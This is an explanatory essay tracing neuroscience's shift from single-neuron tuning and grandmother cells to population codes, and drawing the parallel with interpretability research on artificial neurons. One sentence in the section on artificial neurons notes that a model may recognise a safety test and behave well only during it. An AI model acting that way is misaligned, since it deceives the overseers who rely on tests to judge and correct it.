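# From single-neuron tuning to mixed selectivity, and the parallel change in AI interpretability

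## Neurons, activity patterns and the terms used to describe them

Neuroscience is the study of the brain and the rest of the nervous system. Interpretability research is the study of what happens inside artificial neural networks, the trained programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers in both fields began by asking what single neurons stand for, and described each neuron by the picture, word or movement it responded to. Many neuroscientists now analyse patterns of activity across a whole population of neurons, and many interpretability researchers look for meaningful combinations of neurons.

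A sceptic can argue from this history that a field which chose the wrong unit once may well have done so again, and that interpretability researchers repeated a mistake neuroscientists had already discovered. A more charitable reading is that the recordings remained valid and only the terms for explaining them changed, which is roughly what one would hope for when a science meets data that don't fit its theories. The two cases are also not fully independent. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) links the early work on single artificial neurons to neuroscience's "neuron doctrine", the view that the individual neuron is the structural and functional unit of the nervous system. Judging between the two readings requires some vocabulary, most of which applies to both fields.

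### Recording a biological neuron

A biological neuron signals to other cells with spikes, which are brief electrical pulses. When neuroscientists refer to a neuron's activity, they usually mean its firing rate, the number of spikes per second.

To record spikes in a living animal, a researcher typically lowers a thin electrode into the space between cells. When nearby neurons fire, currents flow through that space and change the voltage at the electrode's tip. One electrode picks up several neurons at once, so the researcher has to work out which spike came from which cell. *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques* (Rey, Pedreira and Quian Quiroga, 2015) describes the usual procedure. Software filters the voltage, often keeping only frequencies between 300 and 3,000 hertz, and marks a candidate spike wherever the signal passes a threshold of three to five times the estimated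 noise. At a given electrode, the spikes of one neuron tend to share a shape, which depends on the form of the cell and on its distance and angle from the tip. A clustering algorithm groups the candidates by shape and assigns each group to a neuron. Researchers can check the groups because a neuron cannot fire again immediately after a spike. If a group contains spikes less than 2.5 milliseconds apart, it probably mixes several cells.

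Errors in assigning spikes to neurons distort the picture of what single neurons respond to. Rey and colleagues point out that neighbouring neurons in the human hippocampus, a structure involved in memory, can fire to unrelated concepts. If the sorting software treats two such neurons as one, they will look like a single cell with two unrelated preferences. The software can also miss neurons that fire rarely, because the spikes of more active neighbours mask theirs.

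The samples are small too, although they are growing. In *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) used two probes with 1,536 recording channels each and recorded an average of 1,139 neurons per session, out of the tens of millions in a mouse brain. For *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025), twelve laboratories inserted 699 probes in 139 mice. Spike sorting gave 621,733 units, many of which mixed signals from several cells. Only 75,708, about one in eight, passed strict checks as well-isolated single neurons.

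In the classical experiment, researchers vary one property of a stimulus and measure one neuron's average firing rate at each value. A graph of the results is the neuron's tuning curve. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, compare a tuned neuron to a radio set to one station. Their classic example is the work of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who showed edges to cats while recording from V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual input. Many V1 neurons fired most at one orientation of the edge and progressively less as the edge rotated away from it, which gives a bell-shaped curve. Firing also depended on the edge's position. A neuron's receptive field is the part of sensory space in which a stimulus can change its firing, such as a small patch of the visual field for a V1 neuron or a patch of skin for a neuron that responds to touch.

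A tuning curve is easy to overinterpret. A neuron that fires most for vertical edges will fire equally for an edge tilted 20 degrees to the left and one tilted 20 degrees to the right, so a decoder needs a second neuron with a different peak to tell the two apart. The neuron also carries little information about small changes near its peak. The curve is flat there, so a slight turn of the edge hardly alters the firing, whereas the same turn on the flanks alters it a good deal. For additive Gaussian noise with a variance of one, Kriegeskorte and Wei give the Fisher information, a measure of how precisely a response distinguishes nearby stimuli, as the squared slope of the tuning curve, f′(θ)², where θ is the stimulus value. This is zero at the peak, so the neuron is worst at distinguishing fine differences around the stimulus it would most naturally be labelled with.

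Kriegeskorte and Wei also warn against mistaking a tuning curve for a mechanism. A neuron's firing depends on attention, recent events and the rest of the network, and the curve leaves all of these out.

### Artificial neurons and layers

An artificial neuron is a small calculation. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero:

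activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

If a neuron has weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of −1, the inputs (3, 1) give 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, so its activation is 4. The inputs (1, 3) give 2 − 3 − 1 = −2, which the nonlinear step changes to an activation of 0. Without this step, any stack of such neurons would amount to a single weighted sum.

A layer is a set of artificial neurons that receive the same inputs. The list of their outputs is the layer's activation vector, which the next layer takes as its input. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain such layers in units called MLP blocks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard form of the block as W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. The matrix W₁ maps the incoming vector h to a larger number of neurons, the nonlinear function σ acts on each neuron separately, and W₂ maps the result back to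 the original size. Newer models use variants of this form.

Developers design the training process that sets a model's weights, but in almost all cases, as Sharkey and colleagues note, they do not understand the resulting mechanisms. Interpretability researchers try to work out those mechanisms. People concerned with AI safety want this knowledge to monitor AI systems for signs of danger, correct them and predict what they will do in new situations, because a model may recognise a safety test and behave well only during the test.

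In one respect, interpretability researchers have a much easier job than neuroscientists. They can read every activation in a network exactly, without electrodes or spike sorting, and they can overwrite any activation and run the network again.

### Activity as a point in space

Suppose two neurons have activities of 3 and 1. On a graph with one axis for each neuron, that activity pattern is the point (3, 1). Three neurons need a third axis, and N neurons need a space of N dimensions, which nobody can picture but where the same arithmetic works. Researchers call this activity space or, for artificial networks, activation space. *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds* (De and Chaudhuri, 2023) describes how a recording becomes a set of points in this space. The experimenter counts each neuron's spikes in a short window of time, and those counts give one point.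 Over many windows, a long recording produces a cloud of points. A language model produces one point per layer for each token (a word or piece of a word).

In this space, each neuron is one axis, and a direction is a weighted combination of neurons. To project an activity pattern onto a direction, one multiplies each neuron's activity by its weight and adds the products. The result measures how far the pattern lies along that direction. If one neuron has a weight of 1 and all the others have 0, the projection is that neuron's activity. Every neuron therefore defines a direction, but most directions combine several neurons. *Geometry of population activity in spiking networks with low-rank structure* includes another simple case, in which all the weights are 1 and the projection divided by the number of neurons, N, is the population's average firing rate.

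The neuron axes have no special role in the geometry. Rotating the whole cloud of points changes each neuron's tuning curve but keeps every distance between two patterns the same. As Kriegeskorte and Wei stress, two populations can therefore have the same arrangement of patterns even when their individual neurons look quite different.

The axes become special when a later step treats each neuron separately, as ReLU does. Barez and colleagues therefore say that the hidden layer of an MLP block has a "privileged basis". A transformer's residual stream, the running total to which each block adds its output, has no such step, so there is no particular reason to expect its axes to be meaningful. Superposition is the idea that a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions by letting the features' directions in this same space overlap.

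### Linear readout

A linear readout computes a weighted sum of neurons' activities and, when the task calls for a yes-or-no answer, compares the sum with a threshold. For example, suppose a readout of two neurons has weights of (1, −2) and a threshold of 0. The pattern (3, 1) gives 3 − 2 = 1, which is above the threshold, so the output is yes. The pattern (1, 2) gives 1 − 4 = −3, so the output is no.

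Two more patterns show that neither neuron alone determines whether the readout is triggered. The pattern (3, 2) gives −1 and does not trigger it, although the first neuron is as active as in (3, 1). The pattern (5, 2) gives 1 and triggers it, although the second neuron is as active as in (1, 2). When the patterns are plotted on a graph, the threshold is a straight line with the triggering patterns on one side. With three neurons it is a plane, and with more neurons it is a flat boundary of higher dimension.

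Neuroscientists like linear readouts partly because a real neuron could plausibly act as one. In *Mixed selectivity*, Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024) use a linear readout as a model of a downstream neuron to ask what it could extract from the cells that feed it. Researchers also fit linear readouts to data. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, mice licked their way along a row of seven spout positions, and on some trials the spout unexpectedly moved backwards. The team trained a separate linear classifier on each brain region to distinguish these trials from the others. Accuracy rose above chance first in the tongue and jaw area of the motor cortex, and later in the superior colliculus, a midbrain region that other studies had linked to rapid corrections of this sort.

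In interpretability research, such a fitted readout is called a linear probe. A successful probe shows that the information is present in a form that a weighted sum can extract, but not whether the network uses it. Barez and colleagues treat a probe as evidence about mechanism only after someone has changed the activations along its direction and tested the effect. The same caution applies to readouts fitted to brain activity.

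How well a linear readout works depends on how the patterns are arranged in the space, in ways theorists are still working out. *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung, 2026) derives four geometric statistics of neural activity that govern how well linear readouts generalise across related tasks.

### Dimensionality and sparsity

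The activity patterns (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) of two neurons lie on a line. No linear readout can respond to the middle one alone, because the weighted sum can only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay the same along a line. If the middle pattern is (2, 3) instead, readout weights of (−1, 1) give sums of 0, 1 and 0, and a threshold of 0.5 picks it out. The dimensionality of a set of patterns is the smallest number of axes, pointing in any direction, needed to locate all of them. The first set has a dimensionality of one and the second a dimensionality of two. More dimensions let a linear readout draw more distinctions. Nonlinear mixed selectivity, in which a neuron's response depends on several independent variables whose effects do not simply add up, is one source of these dimensions.

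A population's activity can have high dimensionality even when it encodes few variables. Kriegeskorte and Wei describe two neurons with wave-shaped tuning to the orientation of an edge, a quarter of a cycle apart. As the edge turns, their activity pattern moves around a circle, which needs two axes even though only orientation varies. De and Chaudhuri call the number of underlying variables the intrinsic dimension and the number of straight axes needed the linear dimension. They show that the linear dimension can be much larger, growing exponentially with D for neurons with bell-shaped tuning to D variables.

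Noise in real recordings scatters the points a little in every direction. Researchers therefore count the axes needed to capture a fixed share of the variation, say 80 per cent, and the count depends on the share they choose.

An activity pattern is sparse if most neurons in it are silent or nearly so, and a single neuron's activity is sparse if it responds on few occasions. The extreme case is the grandmother cell, a hypothetical neuron that responds to only one complex object or person and is the only neuron that represents it. Sparsity differs between brain areas. According to Tye and colleagues, a cue that predicts a shock activates about 10 to 15 per cent of neurons in the amygdala, a region involved in emotional learning, and about 30 to 40 per cent in the prefrontal cortex, which supports planning and flexible behaviour.

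Sparsity and dimensionality are connected through the width of tuning curves. Neurons with narrow tuning curves are active for only a small range of stimuli, which makes the activity patterns sparse. As the stimulus changes, different neurons become active and the pattern moves along new axes. De and Chaudhuri found that, for a single variable, the linear dimension is inversely proportional to the width of the tuning curves, so halving the width roughly doubles the dimension.

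A neuron that is seldom active may still be hard to label. Most neurons in the hippocampus are silent at any given moment, yet Tye and colleagues report cells there whose firing depends jointly on an animal's position, head direction and speed.

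## Grandmother cells, tuned neurons and concept cells

### From edges to faces

The idea that one neuron might stand for one person grew out of Hubel and Wiesel's work on the visual cortex. They called V1 neurons "simple cells" if they respond to an edge at a particular orientation and position. Cells earlier in the pathway respond to small spots of light or darkness. In 1962, Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a simple cell gets its preference by adding up signals from several of these earlier cells whose spots lie along a line. Complex cells, which they thought added up signals from simple cells, respond to an edge of one orientation anywhere within a larger patch. Hypercomplex cells, further along, also need the edge to end inside the patch.

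With each step, the cells become more selective for shape and less sensitive to position. A few more steps of the same kind might produce a cell that responds to a face wherever it appears. But according to *Genealogy of the “Grandmother Cell”* (Gross, 2002), Hubel and Wiesel ended their 1965 paper by calling it "anyone's guess" how far such analysis could go, and thought the three cortical areas they had studied explained only a little of how we perceive everyday shapes.

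In *Integrative Activity of the Brain* (1967), the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski predicted that single neurons would respond to faces, hands, emotional expressions, places and other complex things. He called these neurons gnostic units. He drew on Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy and on evidence from brain damage. Monkeys with lesions in the inferior temporal cortex, on the lower side of the brain, had trouble telling objects apart by sight, and some human patients could no longer recognise one category of thing, such as faces. Konorski inferred that the gnostic units for each category sit together in a "gnostic field", and he drew a map of where the fields should be. Gross wrote 35 years later that the map was remarkably close to what brain imaging had since shown.

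Gross's laboratory at MIT found the first such neurons. Its papers of 1969 and 1972 reported cells in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys that fired selectively to hands or faces. Gross thinks that knowing Konorski's book probably primed the team to look for them. Konorski took the cells as support for his theory. From the early 1980s, other laboratories confirmed and extended the finding.

Most face cells do not meet a strict standard, however. Even the most selective ones usually also fire, more weakly, to a variety of other faces, and different cells are sensitive to different aspects of a face. Gross concluded that a particular grandmother probably corresponds to a pattern across a specialised group of cells. There was also little good evidence that monkeys have cells for fruit or branches, which matter to them too. Gross suggested that faces are unusual because a monkey has to distinguish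 many individuals that look much alike, whereas it does not need to tell one banana from another.

### Lettvin's joke and Barlow's dogmas

The name "grandmother cell" comes from a joke. In about 1969 Jerome Lettvin, who studied vision in frogs at MIT, told his students about a fictional neurosurgeon, Akakhi Akakhievitch, who had found about 18,000 neurons that responded only to a mother, whether in a photograph, in a caricature or upside down. Akakhievitch removed them all from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of a Philip Roth novel. Afterwards Portnoy still understood what a mother was but could not remember his own. Akakhievitch then moved on to grandmother cells.

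All 18,000 cells count as grandmother cells under Gross's definition, because each responds to one thing only and would be enough to represent it without the others. The definition allows any number of cells to do the same job, so it doesn't imply that the death of a single cell could erase the representation of a grandmother. That implication comes from the common picture of the hypothesis as one neuron per person.

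A more careful statement of the single-neuron view came from the British physiologist Horace Barlow, in *Single Units and Sensation* (1972). He put his conclusions as five "dogmas", which in paraphrase are:

1. To understand the nervous system, one needs to study interactions between cells, because behaviour depends on how those interactions are organised. Larger and smaller scales are the wrong place to look.
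2. Sensory systems represent a stimulus as completely as possible with the smallest possible number of active neurons.
3. Experience and development match the trigger feature of each sensory neuron (the stimulus that makes it fire) to patterns that recur in the input.
4. A percept corresponds to activity in a small selection from a very large number of high-level neurons, each of which stands for something about as complex as the meaning of a word.
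5. Rapid firing in such a neuron corresponds to high certainty that its trigger feature is present.

Barlow compared neurons to words. A speaker can describe a new scene by combining familiar words, and he thought that the brain does much the same with neurons. He rejected the grandmother cell, the idea of one cell per object, because a percept has too many aspects for one cell to represent. Seeing your grandmother includes seeing her expression, her coat and where she is standing. Barlow called his neurons "cardinal cells", in contrast to the single "pontifical" cell to which William James had imagined in 1890 that consciousness was attached. Cardinals rank below a pope and are more numerous.

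Combining cells also greatly increases the number of percepts they can represent. With 1,000 cells and only one active at a time, there are 1,000 possible percepts. If any three can be active together, there are about 166 million. A researcher who accepts Barlow's view can still label each neuron, but each label describes only part of a percept.

The dogma about certainty is harder to defend. A V1 neuron fires less when an edge turns away from its preferred orientation or when the edge is faint. Its firing rate alone therefore does not give other cells the probability that an edge at the preferred orientation is present.

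### Did anyone believe in grandmother cells?

Konorski more or less proposed the idea of grandmother cells. Gross regards his gnostic units as virtually identical to what people later called by that name. Almost everyone who used the term in the 1970s used it to argue against the idea, and by 2002 it was a standard straw man in textbook chapters on population coding. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, points out that neuroscientists used the term both for a cell that responds to *my* grandmother and for one that responds to *any* grandmother. Konorski's face units fit the second meaning much better than the first.

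I would not conclude from this that the grandmother cell was only a straw man.

Barwich quotes a 1979 passage in which Hubel and Wiesel ask whether one should expect to find a cell for some very particular item at the end of the hierarchy. They doubted it, but added that "we have no good alternative to offer". Their method was to record one neuron at a time and look for the stimulus that drove it best. If that kept working, it would eventually lead to something like a grandmother cell. By the early 1980s, however, the method had stopped producing surprising results. The vision scientist David Marr complained that nobody had recorded new and clear high-level correlates of perception, and blamed the lack of a theory of what the neurons were computing.

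### Recordings from human patients

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) reported human cells that looked surprisingly like the ones in Lettvin's joke in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*. Their eight patients had epilepsy that did not respond to drugs. Surgeons had placed electrodes in each patient's medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala, to find where the seizures began. Fine wires at the tips of the electrodes also picked up spikes from nearby neurons.

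In a morning session, a patient looked at about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects, some of them chosen after an interview about the patient's interests. The team quickly worked out which pictures had made a unit (one sorted group of spikes) respond. Later the patient saw three to eight views of each of those people or things, six times each. A unit's firing counted as a response only if it exceeded the unit's average baseline by five standard deviations.

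Of 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and those 132 responded on average to only 2.8 per cent of the pictures. One unit in the hippocampus responded to all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, but to none of the other 80 pictures in the session, including some of her with Brad Pitt. A unit in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, her written name and pictures of her in costume as Catwoman, but not to pictures of anyone else as Catwoman.

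To test for invariance, the team measured how well a threshold on a unit's spike count separated pictures of one person from all the others. They gave perfect separation a score of 1 and chance a score of about 0.5, and compared each unit's score with those for 99 randomly chosen sets of pictures. By this test, 51 of the 132 responsive units were invariant to a person, landmark, animal or object, with a median score of 0.94. Eight of the 132 responded selectively to both an individual and that individual's written name.

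In the oddest case, a recording showed a response to pictures of both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient had mistaken the temple for the Opera House, and the written words "Sydney Opera" also triggered the response. The firing matched what the patient thought the picture showed, which is hard to explain by shared visual features.

Neuroscientists now call such neurons concept cells. They are the best evidence for the single-neuron view, and a population code in which every cell responds to a large share of all stimuli cannot account for them. Quian Quiroga and colleagues nevertheless declined to call them grandmother cells, for three reasons. Some units responded to more than one person. The sessions were short and covered a tiny part of what a person can recognise. And the team found effective pictures quickly, which would be extremely unlikely if each cell responded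 to only one thing.

### How many things does a concept cell respond to?

The point about luck can be made precise. Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), defined sparseness, *a*, as the fraction of all the things a person can recognise to which a given neuron responds. If there are U such things, a grandmother cell has *a* = 1/U. Suppose a neuron sees S pictures and responds to s of them. Starting from the assumption that every value of *a* between 0 and 1 is equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the probability density

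f(a | s) = (S + 1) · C(S, s) · aˢ · (1 − a)^(S − s)

where C(S, s) is the number of ways to choose s pictures out of S. The curve peaks at s/S. For a neuron that responded to one picture in 100, the most likely value is therefore 1 per cent, which would mean 100 things out of 10,000.

A single neuron is weak evidence, and an estimate based only on neurons that responded would be too high, so the team extended the method to all the neurons in a session, including silent ones. They applied it to 1,425 units from 34 sessions with 11 patients and found that the most likely sparseness was between 0.2 and 1 per cent. If the region has a billion neurons and a person can recognise 10,000 to 30,000 objects, a sparseness of 0.54 per cent means that each picture activates about 5 million neurons and each neuron responds to between 50 and 150 things. Quian Quiroga later estimated about a million neurons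 per image and a few dozen images per neuron, according to Zimmer (2009) in *Discover* magazine.

A rough calculation shows why a strict grandmother code fits the data badly. An average session had 42 units and 88 pictures. If each unit responded to one thing out of 10,000, and the pictures were a random sample, the expected number of responsive units per session would be 42 × 88 / 10,000, or about 0.37. The actual average was 7.9.

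The researchers chose pictures of things the patients knew rather than a random sample, so Waydo and colleagues treat their figure as an upper bound. Many neurons near an electrode also stay silent throughout a session and aren't counted. A more serious problem is that the cells may represent what is currently familiar or recent, rather than a permanent catalogue of objects. The relevant total might then be a few hundred things, and a cell could respond to only one or a few of them. The calculation is strong evidence against one cell per object if the catalogue contains thousands of objects, but much weaker evidence if the catalogue is short.

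There is also some direct evidence of cells with several preferences. Eight of the 51 invariant units responded to two individuals, or to an individual and an object. Six of the eight were multi-units, in which the software may have merged neighbouring neurons with different preferences, so only two were well-isolated cells.

In some cases, the two things that activate a cell are related. The review *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* notes that the Jennifer Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the television series *Friends*. Another neuron responded to pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name, and less strongly to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. Quian Quiroga and colleagues suggested in 2005 that these neurons help to learn associations, and in *Gnostic cells in the 21st century*, Quian Quiroga gives concept cells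 a key role in forming memories. If so, a cell that comes to respond to two linked people may be part of how the brain stores the link. A defender of grandmother cells could instead argue that seeing Kudrow may make a viewer think of Aniston, and that this thought makes the Aniston cell fire.

### Does context change the response?

In rats and monkeys, neurons in the hippocampus often change their responses when the surroundings or the task change. If concept cells did the same, a label like "Jennifer Aniston" would leave out much of what determines their firing. In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025) tested this with nine patients. Each patient learned four short stories, two about each of two people (or, in some sessions, two places), and later retold them from memory. In one story, the narrator meets Jackie Chan at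 the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas.

Of 737 units, 33 distinguished between the two people or places while the patients were learning the stories. The responses of 32 of these did not differ significantly between the two stories, and none of the other 704 units responded differently to the stories either. A decoder that used all the recorded neurons identified the person or place 84 per cent of the time, but the story only 46 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Failing to find a difference can just mean there is too little data, so the team also tested for equivalence. The responses to the two stories were statistically equivalent in at least 95 per cent of cases.

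Patients saw the same photograph of a person in both stories, which might have made the responses look more alike than they were. But the result also held during recall, when no photograph of the person was on the screen. The patients remembered which story was which, so their brains must hold that information somewhere. Rey and colleagues propose that the brain stores an episode by activating several groups of cells together, one for the person and another for the place. On this account, a concept cell has a stable meaning, but the memory is still a pattern of activity across a population of cells.

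A larger study, *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context* (Bausch, Niediek and colleagues, 2026), found more exceptions among 3,109 neurons recorded in 16 patients. Each trial began with a question, such as "Bigger?" or "Last seen in real life?", which the patient answered by comparing two pictures. The identity of the picture affected 597 neurons, and the question made a significant overall difference to 73 of these but not to the other 524. One neuron responded only to a picture of a hamburger, but more strongly when the question was "Last seen in real life?" The study also identified 50 neurons that responded to particular combinations of picture and question, compared with about three expected by chance.

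The two results differ less than they seem to. A question that sets the patient a task about a picture may affect neurons more than the plot of a story does, and recording four times as many neurons makes rare cells easier to find. Both studies suggest that most concept cells have pure selectivity with respect to context, meaning that their firing depends on the person or object rather than the context. Bausch and colleagues report that a minority also respond to context.

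### The dispute over single-cell representation

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers revived the grandmother cell as a serious hypothesis in 2009. He defines it as a cell that represents a single familiar item and plays no direct part in representing any other. In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers complains that critics attack a version of the theory that nobody has ever held, in which neurons are reserved for faces a person has not yet seen.

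Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, extends the term "grandmother cell" to cells for whole categories, such as animals or houses. This makes the claim easier to support, since there is good evidence for category cells, but it gives up the idea of one cell for one individual. Roy also cites an experiment by Moran Cerf and colleagues, who found four neurons in each patient that responded to four different pictures. They then showed two of the pictures blended together and used the neurons' firing rates to control which one became clearer. By thinking about the target picture, patients made it fully visible in 596 of 864 trials. Thinking about a person can evidently drive the same cell as seeing that person. But an experiment with four pictures cannot show that the cell responds to nothing else.

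The opposing side includes David Plaut and James McClelland, who build neural network models in which concepts are patterns of activity across many units. In *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, they reply that Bowers takes too narrow a view of distributed representation. Highly selective neurons would count against population codes only if every cell in such a code had to respond to many things. Quian Quiroga, whose recordings both sides rely on, also rejects grandmother cells and favours a sparse code, in which a small share of the neurons responds to each thing and each neuron responds to several things.

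In a commentary on Barwich's article, Roy (2020) argues that this position contradicts itself. Roy reasons that if the firing of a concept cell has a meaning, the cell cannot belong to a population code, because single neurons in a population code have no meaning by definition. Few people on the other side would accept that definition, and they have no reason to. Suppose a cell responds to 100 of the 20,000 things a person knows. When it fires, it narrows the possibilities from 20,000 to 100, which is very informative but doesn't identify which of the 100 it is. If a second cell with its own unrelated set of 100 also fires, an average of about 0.5 wrong candidates remain. A third such cell would nearly always leave only the right one. Each cell is therefore informative, even though identification takes several. It would take more in a real brain, where cells tend to respond to related things.

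The two kinds of code may also coexist. Collins and Jin (2006), in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, calculated that grandmother cells can store information efficiently, contrary to the general impression, but only alongside other cells that represent the input in a distributed way. A grandmother cell needs input from other cells to respond when grandmother is present.

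### What would tell the two apart

The most direct test would be to record one neuron while showing the patient everything they can recognise. A grandmother cell would respond strongly to only one item, while a cell in a sparse code would respond to dozens, some of them unrelated. Showing 10,000 pictures six times each, for one second at a time, would take nearly 17 hours. But sessions last about half an hour, researchers can lose track of a neuron within hours, and patients keep their electrodes for only about a week.

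Recordings from many neurons at once allow a more practical test. Researchers could remove from the data every cell that responds most strongly to Jennifer Aniston and check whether a decoder can still detect when her picture is on the screen. If the code is a strict grandmother code, the remaining cells should carry no information about her, whereas many of them should if it is sparse. Successful decoding would be evidence against a strict grandmother code, but Bowers could still answer that the brain ignores the weaker responses the decoder uses.

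To answer that, researchers would have to intervene in the brain, but Lettvin's imaginary surgery would be a poor test because Portnoy would wake up in much the same state under either theory. Suppose that 0.5 per cent of cells respond to Portnoy's mother, and that each of them also responds to about 100 unrelated things. If the surgeon removed them all, Portnoy would lose his concept of his mother, but only about 0.5 per cent of the cells that represent any unrelated person. Activating a single cell would be more informative. A grandmother cell should bring one person to mind, whereas a cell from a sparse code would be consistent with about a hundred possibilities, and other cells would have to fire to determine which.

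## Population codes

In a population code, the pattern of activity across many neurons represents something, such as a person or the direction of a movement. The sparse code that Quian Quiroga favours for people and places is one example, because it takes several cells to identify a person. In other population codes, nearly every cell takes part every time.

People who argue for population codes may mean either of two claims. The weak claim is that many tuned neurons together represent a variable more precisely than any one of them can. The strong claim is that the population's activity pattern, rather than the neuron, is the right unit for explaining what the brain does. Someone can accept the weak claim and still describe the brain neuron by neuron. The two are easy to confuse, partly because the most famous evidence for the weak claim comes from a paper that opens with a version of the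 strong one.

### The population vector

Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986) wrote in the first sentence of *Neuronal Population Coding of Movement Direction* that for many brain functions "the relevant unit is the neuronal population rather than the individual neuron". Their experiment was about reaching. A monkey held down a central button until one of eight surrounding buttons lit up, each 12.5 centimetres away in a different direction, and then reached for it. The team recorded 282 neurons in the arm area of the motor cortex, and 224 of them followed a simple rule:

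firing rate = b + k cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the movement and the neuron's preferred direction, b is a baseline rate, and k is how strongly direction affects the rate. One neuron, with b = 17.4 and k = 17.3, fired about 35 spikes per second for movements in its preferred direction, 17 for movements at right angles to it, and almost none for movements the opposite way. The team found no neurons tuned so sharply that their firing changed for only one or two neighbouring directions.

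As with V1 neurons and edges, one cell is not enough to determine the direction. To combine the cells, the team treated each one as an arrow in its preferred direction and added up the arrows. The sum is the population vector:

P = Σ (dᵢ − bᵢ) Cᵢ

where dᵢ is the firing rate of cell i during the movement, bᵢ is its baseline, and Cᵢ is an arrow of length one in its preferred direction.

Suppose four cells each have k = 1, and the arm moves at 30 degrees in a plane. Each cell's firing changes by the cosine of the angle between the arm's direction and the cell's preferred direction.

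| Preferred direction | Arrow | Change in firing | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0) | 0.87 | (0.87, 0) |
| 90° | (0, 1) | 0.5 | (0, 0.5) |
| 180° | (−1, 0) | −0.87 | (0.87, 0) |
| 270° | (0, −1) | −0.5 | (0, 0.5) |

The contributions add up to (1.73, 1.0), which before rounding points at exactly 30 degrees, although no cell has that preferred direction. Two of the cells fire less than usual, so their weights are negative and reverse their arrows. These two cells contribute as much to the sum as the other two.

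Real cells give a rougher result. Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz (1988), in *Primate Motor Cortex and Free Arm Movements to Visual Targets*, used 475 cells and found an average angle of 14.6 degrees between the population vector and the movement. A 12.5-centimetre reach with that error would miss by about 3 centimetres. Other ways of weighting the cells gave average errors between 10 and 35 degrees. The brain has far more cells and may combine them differently. Still, in one example the vector already pointed the right way 160 milliseconds before the arm moved.

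The 1988 paper also states that the method would be exact if each tuning curve were symmetric around its peak, the preferred directions were evenly spread, and b and k were unrelated to preferred direction. If the 270-degree cell in the example died, the preferred directions would no longer be evenly spread, and the vector would point at 16 degrees instead of 30. A large population can lose a cell with little harm. In the monkey data, precision levelled off at about 150 cells.

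The population vector can fail badly when cells are tuned differently. In *Population coding in mouse visual cortex*, it did much worse than more complex decoders at identifying the direction a stimulus was moving. Most of the cells responded to two opposite directions, so their arrows tended to cancel out. The other decoders used the same cells, so the cells carried information about direction that the population vector missed.

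The calculation still depends on tuned cells, because it requires first measuring each cell's preferred direction. Barlow, who expected percepts to involve a small number of active neurons, might have objected to how many cells take part, but probably not to labeling each cell with a preferred direction.

### Coarse coding

The four cells are precise because they are broadly tuned. If each responded only to movements within 45 degrees of its preferred direction, movements at 10 and 40 degrees would produce the same pattern. With cosine tuning, every direction produces a different one. In this scheme, called coarse coding, each neuron responds to a wide range of values, and the precision comes from the overlap between the ranges.

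The benefit can be measured with Fisher information, which for one of these cells, with noise of variance one, is the squared slope of the cosine curve, sin²θ. If the noise in the four cells is independent, their information adds up to sin²θ + cos²θ + sin²θ + cos²θ = 2 for every direction. Some of the cells are on a steep part of their curves whichever way the arm moves.

Panzeri, Macke and colleagues (2015) explain in *Neural population coding* that adding neurons whose tuning curves don't overlap extends the range of stimuli a population covers, while adding neurons with overlapping curves improves discrimination where the curves overlap.

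Colour vision also depends on coarse coding. *Vectorial principles of sensorimotor decoding* (Tsytsarev, Volnova and colleagues, 2025), a review of such codes, describes three types of cone in the retina, each sensitive to a broad band of wavelengths. The relative strength of their responses distinguishes a great many hues, but some different inputs become indistinguishable. For example, a suitable mixture of red and green light excites the cones just as pure yellow light does, so the two look the same.

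The review also describes the leech, which comes close to the four-cell example. Each of its segments has four pressure-sensitive cells with cosine tuning, and their preferred locations are evenly spaced around the body. From the four spike counts, researchers could estimate where something had touched the leech to within about 3 per cent of the body's circumference, or 11 degrees. The leech's own reflex, which bends its body away from the touch, was off by 8 per cent. The cells therefore carry enough information to guide the reflex, but the comparison doesn't prove that the reflex depends on this code.

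### From cell assemblies to the population doctrine

The strong claim is older than the population vector. In the 1930s, the neuroscientist Rafael Lorente de Nó argued that neurons in many parts of the nervous system form loops in which activity could keep circulating after a stimulus ended. Donald Hebb built on this idea in 1949, proposing that correlated activity changes the strength of the connections between neurons, linking them into "cell assemblies", and that activity circulating in these assemblies produces memories and behaviours. One neuron can belong to several assemblies. Recording a single cell shows it firing but not the loop that keeps it firing, and Hebb concluded that the assembly should be the basic unit.

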